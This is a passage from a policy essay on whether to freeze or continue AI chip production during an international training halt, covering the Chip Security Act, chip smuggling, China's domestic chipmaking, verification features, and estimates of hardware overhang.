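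### What American law and rules require

American efforts have concentrated on stopping smuggling, so they mostly deal with where chips are. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification for advanced AI chips to keep them out of countries of concern, but it didn't oblige chip companies to do anything.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further by directing the Commerce Department to require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism for exported advanced AI chips. As of early December 2026 it was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed the defense bill every year for half a century.

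The Chip Security Act wouldn't necessarily require a new feature in the chip. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), counts periodic audits at the customer's site as a security mechanism, and Commerce would choose which mechanisms to require. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the audits don't have to be random, so owners could prepare for them.

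Under the committee's text, Commerce would have one year to impose the basic requirement, two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and then up to two more to require them if it chose to. Stronger features might therefore not become compulsory until around the end of 2030. The final wording may differ, although Eastland's sources say negotiators made only minimal changes.

The chip industry and lawmakers disagree about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it. They never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*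 (2026), and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Foster's account became more believable on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia presented the requirement as a way to fight smuggling and diversion, but gave no start date. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each had the power of three H100s, that would be less than 1 percent of the estimated world fleet at the end of 2026.

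The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November 2026 deals with who uses the chips. Companies need a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to firms headquartered in China and some other countries. A data center may also need one if it starts using chips it already has for such a customer, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The rule applies to the data center's operator and requires no change to the chips. It is closer than the location measures to a restriction on training, because it aims to keep Chinese firms away from clusters that could train advanced models.

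These measures would help with only part of a training halt because they cover exports, and most AI computing power is in the United States. Nothing in the Chip Security Act would give Chinese officials any assurance about the chips there. The bill's most useful provision might be an optional one that Rehman points out, which lets Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. That record would be very useful to inspectors looking for undeclared chips.

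### Which features would justify continued production

Location verification doesn't justify five more years of full chip production. Installed Nvidia chips can already run a version of it, and a chip's location reveals nothing about training. A more secure version would need new chips, but inspectors at monitored sites would make it mostly unnecessary.

The same is true of link limits and memory wipes, for a better reason. They provide real evidence about training, and technicians can apply them to existing chips. FlexHEG modules would need factories, but those factories would make small secure processors and enclosures, which a freeze on AI chips could exempt.

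However, the best licences and meters for resisting tampering by a state would be built into new chips. They could let owners run chips outside monitored sites and with fewer inspectors, which would matter most for universities and small companies with too few chips to justify a permanent inspection team. This is a good reason to resume or continue production once a design has survived serious attempts to break it, but not to produce ordinary chips in the meantime.

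The best reason to replace installed chips would be to switch to chips that can run models but are bad at training them. Firmware updates can't reliably remove an installed chip's ability to train, but a new design might leave it out. Officials would then have less to fear from missing chips. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium, with a lead time of one to four years.

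Today's inference chips aren't restricted enough to prevent training. Amazon sells one called Inferentia, and Scher and Thiergart cite an engineer's account of using it for training. Companies have designed such chips to run inference cheaply, and no customer has asked them to make training difficult. For a training halt, designers would have to make training difficult on purpose, and other engineers would have to spend a long time trying to get around the restrictions. Some existing designs may already come close, because they can perform operations only in a fixed order. Engineers could start testing those now, before any government has to decide what the factories should make.

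## Whether rival governments would accept and keep the new chips

Verification features are useful only if governments are willing to install the chips that carry them, the chips stay in the data centers where inspectors expect them, and factories in every country build the features in. None of this is assured. China's government has objected to chips that Americans might be able to track, smugglers have carried American chips into China, and Huawei makes AI chips that no American rule covers.

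### Why a government would distrust the chip

An operating licence that lets inspectors stop a forbidden training run would also let a hostile government stop the computers in a hospital or a bank. A location check is less dangerous, but it could reveal where a military keeps its chips. Even Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software would worry a rival. TecnoAndroid reports that the program on the owner's servers only reads data and is open source, so owners can check what it does. But the program sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service, so a Chinese owner would have to trust an American company with it.

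On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia sold in China, and to submit supporting documents. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator noted that some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and said American AI experts had disclosed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Neither point is evidence that the H20 contained such a function. Nvidia said that its chips have no "backdoors" for remote access or control (Fortune, 2025).

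The suspicion had some basis, though. Reuters had reported that Representative Foster was planning a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act turned out milder. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. But American officials and courts would decide what counts as due process, which wouldn't reassure a Chinese owner. And Foster now plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). A government that accepted a location check today could reasonably expect to be asked for an off switch later.

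Nvidia opposes off switches too. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that let the government read the messages it protected. Researchers found basic flaws in the system, and the government's access made users trust it less. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, and a feature that two governments had agreed on wouldn't be a secret backdoor. But the security risk applies to any licence scheme, because whoever stole the signing keys, or found a flaw in the circuit that checks licences, might be able to stop every chip at once.

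### What joint design and inspection could prove

Governments would worry that a rival had hidden a switch or listening device in the chips it sold them, and that it had left the verification feature out of the chips it made for itself. The proposed remedies address these two worries to different degrees.

Joint design and open specifications would let engineers from both countries look for flaws before production began. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop open-source, thoroughly vetted designs for the parts of a chip that check its software and protect its data. But a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Nvidia would also be unlikely to publish the design of the rest of the chip, where something could easily be hidden among billions of transistors.

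Inspecting a sample of the chips would help a government check for a hidden off switch. If the maker has altered one chip in a hundred, a buyer who takes apart 300 chips chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip. At around $30,000 each, the samples would cost about $9 million, which is very little for a government. Sampling works well for this purpose because an off switch would have to be in a large share of the chips to cripple a country. It works less well for inspectors checking that a government has kept the verification feature. A government that wanted 10,000 chips without the feature, out of 10 million, would need to alter only one in a thousand, and inspectors would then need about 3,000 samples for the same 95 percent chance.

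These calculations assume that inspectors would recognize an altered chip. Baker and colleagues list checking whether a scan of a chip's physical layout matches its design file as an unsolved problem. Even a perfect match would not reveal a flaw that one side had hidden in the agreed design.

Splitting control of the keys would address sabotage more directly, but the result depends heavily on the approval rule. If a chip needs regular permission from both governments, either one can stop it by refusing. If instead a chip stops only when both governments order it to, neither can sabotage the other, but a government that breaks the agreement can keep its own chips running. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For example, the two governments and three neutral countries could each hold a key, and a chip would run as long as any three of the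 five had signed its licence. Neither government could then stop a chip alone, but the other four parties could together stop a cheater's chips. The governments would have to agree on the neutral countries, and they would still need proof that no sixth key would work.

It might be easier to leave the AI chip untrusted and put the verification in something simpler. Both sides could vet the devices that Baker and colleagues would use to intercept data passing between chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues combine special-purpose devices like these with a data center that both sides have verified and that can run calculations without revealing private data. They judge that governments couldn't verify rules on data-center computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are pessimistic, including that developers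 can train large models across many small sites and that the rules would cover secret military work. Both sides would have to examine the devices and the shared data center as carefully as they would the chips, but there would be far less circuitry to examine, and the design could be public from the start.

If governments refused to trust chips with built-in controls, a rule allowing factories to make only those chips would be pointless. A freeze wouldn't depend on anyone trusting a chip, but neither would continuing to make ordinary chips for monitored sites. Distrust of the chips is therefore more an argument against relying on them to replace the existing stock than an argument for stopping the factories. Distrust could also undermine a partial freeze, because a government that rejected a circuit its own engineers had helped design might also refuse to let inspectors into a plant that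 still made phone chips.

### Chips that leave their declared places

The best-documented case of suspected diversion is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected the company with Singapore's police that June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia were then sent elsewhere. Malaysia has also opened an inquiry into whether companies re-exported the chips.

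The no-sell listing may not have stopped the supply. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed. An investigation published in October 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of chips into China. According to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, Megaspeed says it has complied with all laws, and the US government announced no charges against the company or its former head when it confirmed the criminal investigation in November 2026.

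At the mid-2025 price of an H100, $2 billion would buy about 67,000 of them. If the claim is true, one intermediary could have supplied two-thirds of the 100,000 H100-equivalents that governments might set as the limit for a secret project. In another case, prosecutors accuse a Californian of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 10,000 H100s at the same price. These figures are rough because smugglers often move whole servers, which contain other expensive parts.

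In all, American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over smuggling that the government values at billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which would be worth about $20 billion at $30,000 a chip. Both figures could be right if investigators have found only some of the smuggling. According to Infobae, Nvidia called the diversion that authorities and journalists have found "insignificant" and tiny compared with the computing power China already has. But Epoch AI's estimate is more than six times the 100,000 limit.

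Much of the difficulty is enforcement. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that investigators must follow chips through many companies and countries, and that the Commerce Department's export bureau has very few resources for this. A location check could have warned officials if Megaspeed's servers had left Malaysia, provided that owners were required to keep it running. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't said what happens to foreign customers who don't comply with its new tracking requirement.

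The Chip Security Act would show officials where chips are but would not let them disable a smuggled one. Operating licences would let them do so, because a chip in a secret data center couldn't renew its licence without being detected. Licences therefore protect against smuggling better than location checks do, but a rival government would find them the hardest measure to accept.

Chips can serve forbidden users without being moved. Megaspeed rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese companies, which a location check would not flag. The Commerce Department's new rule requires overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. During a halt, inspectors would need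 similar records of end users for every large data center, including those in the United States.

Heavy smuggling of new chips would be a good reason to freeze production, but a freeze wouldn't stop anyone from smuggling the tens of millions of H100-equivalents already in use. It would probably make smuggling more profitable, because chips would become scarcer and more expensive. If investigators couldn't keep track of installed chips, the halt would be in trouble with or without a freeze. If they lost track mainly of chips in transit from the factories, a freeze would have a real advantage until chips with strong licences were available.

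### How much China makes for itself

American rules and chip designs don't cover chips that Chinese companies design and make in China. So far there are few of these. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, cites public estimates that American firms would make at least 20 times as much AI computing power as Chinese firms in 2025, and at least 50 times as much in 2026. If that is right, Chinese output in 2026 was at most about 650,000 H100-equivalents, out of an estimated 33 million worldwide.

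The estimates date from December 2025, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has sped up since then. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the training version of Huawei's next chip will arrive three quarters earlier than planned, and that the company admits it can't make enough chips to meet demand. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Huawei's head, Eric Xu, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, although he concedes that Nvidia's share there is hard to measure. Huawei exports only small numbers because its factories can't yet satisfy Chinese customers.

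High-bandwidth memory is one likely bottleneck for Chinese chipmakers. No Chinese manufacturer can make it in volume yet, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, and the United States bars Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling it to China. Huawei uses memory of its own design but doesn't say who makes it. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, is reportedly in early trials of a recent type of high-bandwidth memory, and is building factories that could help it more than double its wafer output. The bottleneck might therefore ease during a long halt.

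China's share of new chips would rise sharply if only American-designed chips were frozen. The figures below start from Chinese output of 650,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and assume that every chip lasts five years. They count only Chinese chips made after the halt begins in January 2027. The doubling in the last row is an illustration, not a forecast.

| What factories do from 2027 | New Chinese chips in use, end of 2029 (million H100-equivalents) | Share of world stock | New Chinese chips in use, end of 2031 (million H100-equivalents) | Share of world stock |
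|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone produces at the 2026 rate | 2 | 1% | 3 | 2% |
| Only Chinese factories produce, at the 2026 rate | 2 | 4% | 3 | 100% |
| Only Chinese factories produce, and output doubles each year | 9 | 17% | 40 | 100% |

The 100 percent figures are based on all the other chips having worn out by then. In practice, other countries would restart their factories long before that. But even in 2027, Chinese factories working at the 2026 rate would make 100,000 H100-equivalents, the example limit for a secret project, in about eight weeks. An American freeze without Chinese participation would therefore probably not last long.

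### How China would respond to chips with controls

Controls on American chips would probably push Chinese buyers toward Huawei, as earlier restrictions did. After the US government blocked sales of the H20 in 2025, Chinese officials urged companies to switch to domestic chips. Xu says that China won't accept outsiders deciding whether it can have a product, and that Huawei's chips are less powerful than imported ones but their supply is assured. Software is also an obstacle, because developers built their tools around Nvidia's chips, but it is shrinking. DeepSeek, which has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year, recently released tools to help other developers use them.

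Chinese companies might still buy American chips with controls if they had no alternative. In late 2025, Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly lobbying their government for permission to buy Nvidia's H200, which was then about 30 percent more powerful than Huawei's best chip. Phillips-Robins expected the Chinese government to make customers keep using Huawei's chips and let foreign ones fill the gaps. If so, China would install some American chips with controls in the first few years and fewer as Huawei's output grew.

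Replacing China's old chips with governable American ones would require Washington to sell China powerful chips again, which is unlikely under current policy. Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 in China, and Eastland reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the defense bill a measure that would block sales of more advanced chips for at least 18 months. Unless that policy changes, new chips in Chinese data centers would be Huawei's or smuggled.

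Any scheme to replace old chips with new ones that carry verification features would need Chinese factories to build in the same feature, which might be technically feasible. Huawei plans new chips in 2027 and 2028 and has named one for 2029, so the feature could go into one of those designs if it were ready in time. Chinese officials have objected to tracking functions that only Americans would control. They might see a feature shared by both countries' chips differently, particularly if Chinese inspectors could also check the factories that make Nvidia's chips.

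China would find inspection harder to accept. Inspectors would need to see where Huawei's memory comes from, how many working chips its factories produce and which foreign machines they use. American officials could use the same information to decide which suppliers and machines to cut off next. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes the Match Act, a bill that would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. China would have little reason to open its factories while that campaign continued. The two governments could reduce the problem by using inspectors from neutral countries and by suspending new equipment restrictions for as long as China complied, but American lawmakers would resist the suspension.

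If China refused inspection, both a production freeze and continued production of governable chips would fail, but the freeze would fail sooner. Under a freeze, only uninspected Chinese factories would be adding to the world's computing power, and the American government would face great pressure to let production restart at home. If production of governable chips continued elsewhere, those chips would far outnumber China's for years, and other countries would have less reason to abandon the agreement. They still couldn't rule out a forbidden training run in China, because 650,000 uninspected H100-equivalents a year would be more than enough for one.

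A freeze would have the advantage if China were willing to close its factories but not to open them to inspectors. China might prefer that if it valued the secrecy of its methods more than several years of output. It would give up much less current production than the United States would, though it would be giving up an industry it has spent years trying to build. But without inspectors inside, it would also have to close any plants that make both phone chips and AI chips.

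## How much a larger chip stock would speed up AI after a halt

A training halt could end because governments agree it is safe to resume, or because one of them leaves the agreement. Either way, companies could start training on the chips made during the halt. People who want to stop chip production fear that AI would then improve much faster than before the halt. Whether they are right depends on how many extra chips there would be and how much those chips would speed up AI progress.

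### What accumulates and what releases it

*Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post from the research group AI Impacts, defines an overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. An overhang's size can be expressed in orders of magnitude of training compute, so an overhang of one order of magnitude means a company could start a training run ten times as large as any before the halt.

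An overhang speeds up progress only if the limit on training ends suddenly or someone evades it, and companies can then catch up to where they would have been. A limit could end suddenly if a law expired, a court struck it down, or a government panicked about a rival, as Americans did after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. An agreement between the United States and China would end if either left. If governments instead raised the limit a little each year, companies could use the extra chips only gradually.

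A sudden jump worries people more than steady growth because it leaves less time at each step. Suppose AI would have taken three years to get from one level to the next without a halt. If companies instead halted for three years and then made the same progress in a few months, they would reach the higher level at about the same date, but safety researchers would have far less time to study the models in between, and governments would have less time to respond to them. AI Impacts argues that time is most valuable shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, when researchers can work on models that resemble the dangerous ones. The halt would also give researchers three years with the existing models, which would help but probably wouldn't make up for the loss.

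Companies probably couldn't catch up completely. They learn from each large training run how to do the next one, so a company that skipped several sizes of run would make more mistakes.

One reader of the AI Impacts post pointed out that extra chips matter for running AI as well as for training it. GPT-4 was probably trained on about 10,000 GPUs, and about eight can run a copy of it, so those chips could run more than 1,000 copies at once. If a company had a model that could do AI research, a larger stock would let it run more copies on that research without training anything. A halt that allowed inference would have to forbid this use separately.

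### The chip stock after a three-year halt

Suppose a halt begins in January 2027 with the estimated 53 million H100-equivalents and lasts three years. If governments freeze production and chips last exactly five years, about 7 million retire and 46 million remain. If factories keep making 33 million a year and no chip retires, the stock reaches 152 million, almost three times its starting size. If the stock triples each year, it ends up 27 times as large. AI 2027 projected 2.25-fold yearly growth, which would make the stock about 11 times as large.

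| What factories do for three years | Stock at the end (million H100-equivalents) | Compared with the start | Training compute if a quarter of the stock switches | Training compute if half switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make no AI chips | 46 | 0.9 times | 12 | 23 |
| Produce at the 2026 rate | 152 | 2.9 times | 38 | 76 |
| Increase the stock 2.25-fold a year | 600 | 11 times | 150 | 300 |
| Triple the stock every year | 1,430 | 27 times | 360 | 720 |

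The last row is hard to believe. At the rate OpenAI's data centers used electricity in late 2025, 1.4 billion H100-equivalents would need about 1,600 gigawatts, more than three times the average electricity consumption of the United States. Even if new chips used half as much electricity, the power stations to run them wouldn't exist by 2030.

The constant-output estimate is probably too low if factories make the same number of chips each year, because newer chips are more powerful. If chips improved 1.35-fold each year, as in the older AI 2027 projection, the stock would reach about 240 million, or 4.5 times its starting size.

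The post *Against argument from overhang risk* argues that a recent hardware shortage makes a sharp jump after a pause unlikely, presumably because companies that are short of chips have none to spare. One reader objected that Nvidia could release three generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, so that the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power. That estimate looks far too high, because Nvidia has taken about two years over each generation of the gaming chips in the reader's example, and a 1.35-fold yearly improvement compounds to only about 2.5-fold in three years.

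The share of chips that companies could switch to training is a guess. If every company had used its chips as OpenAI did in 2025, about 27 million of the 53 million H100-equivalents would have been doing research and training before the halt. Companies would have moved these chips to serving customers during the halt, and moving them back would be costly because the chips would stop earning money, customers might have come to depend on them, and owners who had borrowed to build data centers for inference would need years of revenue to repay the loans. Many of the new sites might also be too small, or have links too slow, for a large training run. But a company that expected its rivals to race would probably switch its chips back anyway, and a government could order it to.

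This share matters a lot if output has stayed constant. If half of the chips switched to training, companies would have almost three times as much computing power for it as before the halt. If a quarter switched, they would have 1.4 times as much, and if only a tenth did, they would have less than before. But after three years of tripling, even a tenth of the stock would provide more than five times the computing power they had for training before the halt.

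### How much progress extra chips would bring

The best available estimate of the link between chips and AI progress comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). The paper measures progress by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

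In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used for training, multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms. The foundation Open Philanthropy calls this product effective compute. For example, one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithms improve when researchers spend computing power on experiments, and that new ideas may get harder to find. Because the time horizon and research computing power both grew at steady rates, they conclude that the two growth rates are proportional. If growth in computing power halved, growth in the time horizon would also halve, or fall by about 45 percent if research staff kept growing as before.

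This suggests that a freeze would slow AI considerably if training continued. Whitfill and colleagues project that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029 if computing power grows more slowly from about 2028, as OpenAI's spending forecasts imply.

They tested part of their theory on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. Models trained with ten times as much computing power had time horizons about 2.8 times as long, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

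Whitfill and colleagues didn't apply this result to a halt, but it allows a rough estimate. If a company could use 2.9 times as much computing power for its first new model, that model's time horizon would be about 1.6 times as long, equal to five months of progress on the 2019–2025 trend. With 27 times as much, it would be about 4.5 times as long, or 15 months of progress. So even in the extreme case, the extra chips alone would at first make up for less than half of a three-year halt.

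The extra chips would also speed up experiments, which would lead to better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate in which 10 percent more experimental computing power eventually makes algorithms about 9.5 percent better. If algorithms had stood still during the halt, the 27-fold increase would eventually make the time horizon about 18 times as long, equal to about two and a half years of progress at older rates. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that progress appears to have accelerated, although METR's test has become too easy to measure it well. If he is right, the same gains would amount to fewer months of progress.

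Algorithms might keep improving during a halt, especially if it banned only large training runs. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make training about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a wide uncertainty range of about 2 to 37 times. At a threefold yearly improvement, three years of research alone would raise effective compute 27-fold. Even if chip production were frozen for those three years, effective compute would reach about 23 times its starting level, compared with almost 80 times if production continued at a constant rate. Both figures are probably too high, because researchers would have to work without large training runs. In the model, algorithmic progress also slows when the computing power for experiments stops growing. Still, a production freeze alone would leave a considerable software overhang.

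The model also excludes the scenario that worries Forethought most, in which AI systems do the research themselves and computing power doesn't hold them back. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that, once AI has fully automated AI research, software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching its limits. Effective compute for training has recently risen about tenfold a year, so at that rate this would amount to 6 to 16 years of progress without any extra chips. Forethought acknowledges that the estimate involves a good deal of guesswork. If it is even roughly right, a freeze on chip production couldn't prevent an intelligence explosion, but it would keep newly made chips from speeding one up.

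### The "dry tinder" warning

Forethought compares Plan A to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures for studying fire safely. If the fire gets in, the dry tinder makes it spread much faster. Plan A also uses "dry tinder" to describe computing power that would make a resumed race faster. One of its authors warns that this could easily leave the world in more danger than if it had never slowed down.

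The warning is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Forethought uses Plan A's growth figures to calculate that an explosion would be 25 times as fast if the deal broke down in 2033, after a hundredfold increase in computing power, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

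By the same rule, a year-long explosion would take about six months after a three-year halt with constant chip output, and about five weeks if the chip stock had tripled every year. If chip production had been frozen, it would take slightly more than a year. Continued production would therefore be dangerous even at a constant rate, though much less dangerous than the hundredfold growth under Plan A.

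One commenter on the Forethought essay doubts that an intelligence explosion could take as little as a day. If a researcher has to wait a week for an experiment's results, more chips won't bring them any sooner. Suppose such waits make up a tenth of an explosion that would otherwise take a year, or about five weeks. Speeding up everything else 25-fold would then shorten the explosion to about seven weeks, rather than the two weeks it would take if the waits sped up too, and no number of chips could bring it below five. The commenter is probably right about the extreme figures, but seven weeks would still give governments very little time to notice what is happening and agree on a response.

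A larger stock would also make the halt less stable. More companies and countries would have enough chips for a dangerously fast intelligence explosion, and a government that suspected one of them of cheating would be tempted to move first. Plan A would add a software overhang, because companies would have to publish their algorithms and officials would then ban the ones they judged too dangerous. Anyone who broke the agreement could start using the banned algorithms immediately.

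How much a chip overhang matters depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with. Forethought points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster couldn't make things much worse. But if the risk would otherwise be 10 percent, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could create a new danger. People who are moderately worried about AI therefore have more reason to fear an overhang than people who think any intelligence explosion would be fatal.

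Another commenter on the essay thinks the chips are the main danger with or without a halt. In this view, today's language models learn new skills too slowly to cause an intelligence explosion soon, but their revenue pays for an enormous number of chips that whoever finds a better method could use. If that is right, the greater danger would keep growing during a halt that stopped large training runs but let chip factories continue.

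### Pauses in other technologies

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023) reports a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress for a technology that had paused for an outside reason, such as a ban or a war, and then quickly returned to its old trend because an important component had kept improving. The search found no good example.

Land speed records came closest. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, but engineers continued to develop jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they didn't quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. Few people had tried to use the engines sooner, partly because record-breaking cars had little economic or military value.

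In a LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, the author considers the American navy between the world wars as another possible case of overhang. But the navies of the other great powers don't show the same pattern, and the author thinks a navy's size depends more on the international situation than on technology.

AI Impacts offers three possible explanations for the lack of examples. First, governments rarely lift bans completely. In 1974, for example, scientists agreed to a temporary ban on experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a year later they replaced it with strict guidelines. Second, investors and talented people leave a banned field, and the people are slow to come back. Third, a ban reduces demand for the technology's main component, so the component improves more slowly. AI Impacts therefore expects AI progress to resume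 at a similar or slower rate after a pause.

These explanations apply less well to a training halt that leaves chip factories open. An agreement between rival governments can end overnight, whereas a national regulation has officials and supporters who defend it. Companies would keep selling answers from existing models and could use the revenue to pay their researchers, although some would probably leave. And governments would be deliberately keeping AI's main component in production so that new chips could replace old ones. The historical record is better evidence that freezing chip production would prevent a hardware overhang than that continuing it would be safe.

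A reader also objected to AI Impacts that research into the technology itself limited progress in most of the other cases, whereas a shortage of computing power may limit AI. That would make AI more like the jet-powered cars than like most of the technologies in the graphs. Whitfill and colleagues found a fairly steady relationship between computing power and results, which gives this objection some support.

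### Whether governable chips count as overhang

A governable chip that can't train a forbidden model doesn't add to the training overhang. If every chip made during the halt had an operating licence that officials would refuse to renew for unauthorized training, a stock of 152 million H100-equivalents would contain at most 53 million that could be used in a race. But this holds only while the controls work and someone still has a reason to enforce them.

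A location check wouldn't reduce the overhang, because a chip can train a model while reporting its location. Monitoring sites would stop limiting training when the inspectors left. Slow links between groups of chips might limit training for somewhat longer, but technicians could replace the networking equipment once nobody stopped them.

A licence's usefulness depends on who renews it. If an American chip needed only the American government's permission, it would run without restriction from the day the United States left the agreement. Under Plan A, the rival government renews the licences, so they could still restrict chips after the agreement had failed. This makes them the most useful against an overhang. Forethought warns that a country planning to break the agreement might first secretly disable the shutdown mechanism. Doing this chip by chip might take months or years, but exploiting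 a shared flaw might be much faster.

The time needed to remove the controls matters more as the chip stock grows. A control that delayed a cheater by three months would give other governments a useful warning if a freeze had kept the stock small and an intelligence explosion would take a year. The control would be at least as valuable if a larger stock cut the explosion to two weeks, because the delay would last more than six times as long as the explosion. But if engineers secretly defeated the control beforehand, other governments would have only the two weeks.

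Chips that can run models but are bad at training them would add the least to the training overhang, and this limitation wouldn't depend on anyone's cooperation. They could still run many copies of an AI that does research, which could speed up an intelligence explosion once such an AI existed. But researchers would need other chips for training experiments, and those chips would become the bottleneck.

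### How likely an agreement is to break down

Plan A estimates that its agreement has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives the figure as roughly 48 percent. He objects that the plan takes for granted the political change it depends on, so he would presumably expect an agreement to be hard to reach as well as to keep.

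Astral Codex Ten cites arms control as a reason to expect a halt to break down. START and New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

If the risk were the same every year, a 48 percent chance over ten years would mean about 6 percent a year, or 18 percent over three years and 28 percent over five. The estimate is for Plan A, though, and a training halt might do better or worse. With fewer chips in the world, cheating would bring a smaller advantage, so governments might be less tempted to leave. But companies would be giving up more advanced models, and their pressure on governments to end the halt would probably grow.

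One of Plan A's authors considers a breakdown a larger danger than a secret project that overtakes the legal ones, estimating that a breakdown is more than twice as likely and would lead to only slightly better outcomes. Inspectors who kept track of every chip would help prevent a secret project. They would do much less about a breakdown, because the chips used in the race would be the declared ones in known data centers.

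The size of the chip stock would depend on when the agreement failed. With constant output and a five-year chip life, the stock would level off at about 165 million H100-equivalents after five years, because factories would only be replacing worn-out chips. A breakdown in the tenth year would release no more computing power than one in the fifth. If the stock kept growing, each extra year would make a breakdown more dangerous. Under a freeze on chip production, most of the old chips would be gone by the fifth year, and developers resuming the race would have to wait for factories to make new ones.

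## Arrangements between free production and a freeze

Freezing chip production would limit the computing power available for training if the agreement collapsed, but it would leave people with less to use in the meantime. Several arrangements would give governments some of the benefits of both a freeze and continued production.

To compare them, suppose again that a halt begins in January 2027 with 53 million H100-equivalents of ordinary chips. Factories can make 33 million more each year, chips last five years, and the first governable chips are ready for production after two years. The table shows the results at the end of the third year. Unverified computing power includes all chips with no built-in control, even those that inspectors watch at monitored sites. Civilian computing power is what people could use for permitted work such as running existing models.

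| What governments do (million H100-equivalents after three years) | Unverified | Total | Civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow ordinary chips throughout | 145 | 145 | 145 |
| Allow ordinary chips for two years, then only governable ones | 112 | 145 | 145 |
| Freeze production throughout | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Freeze for two years, then allow only governable chips | 46 | 79 | 79 |
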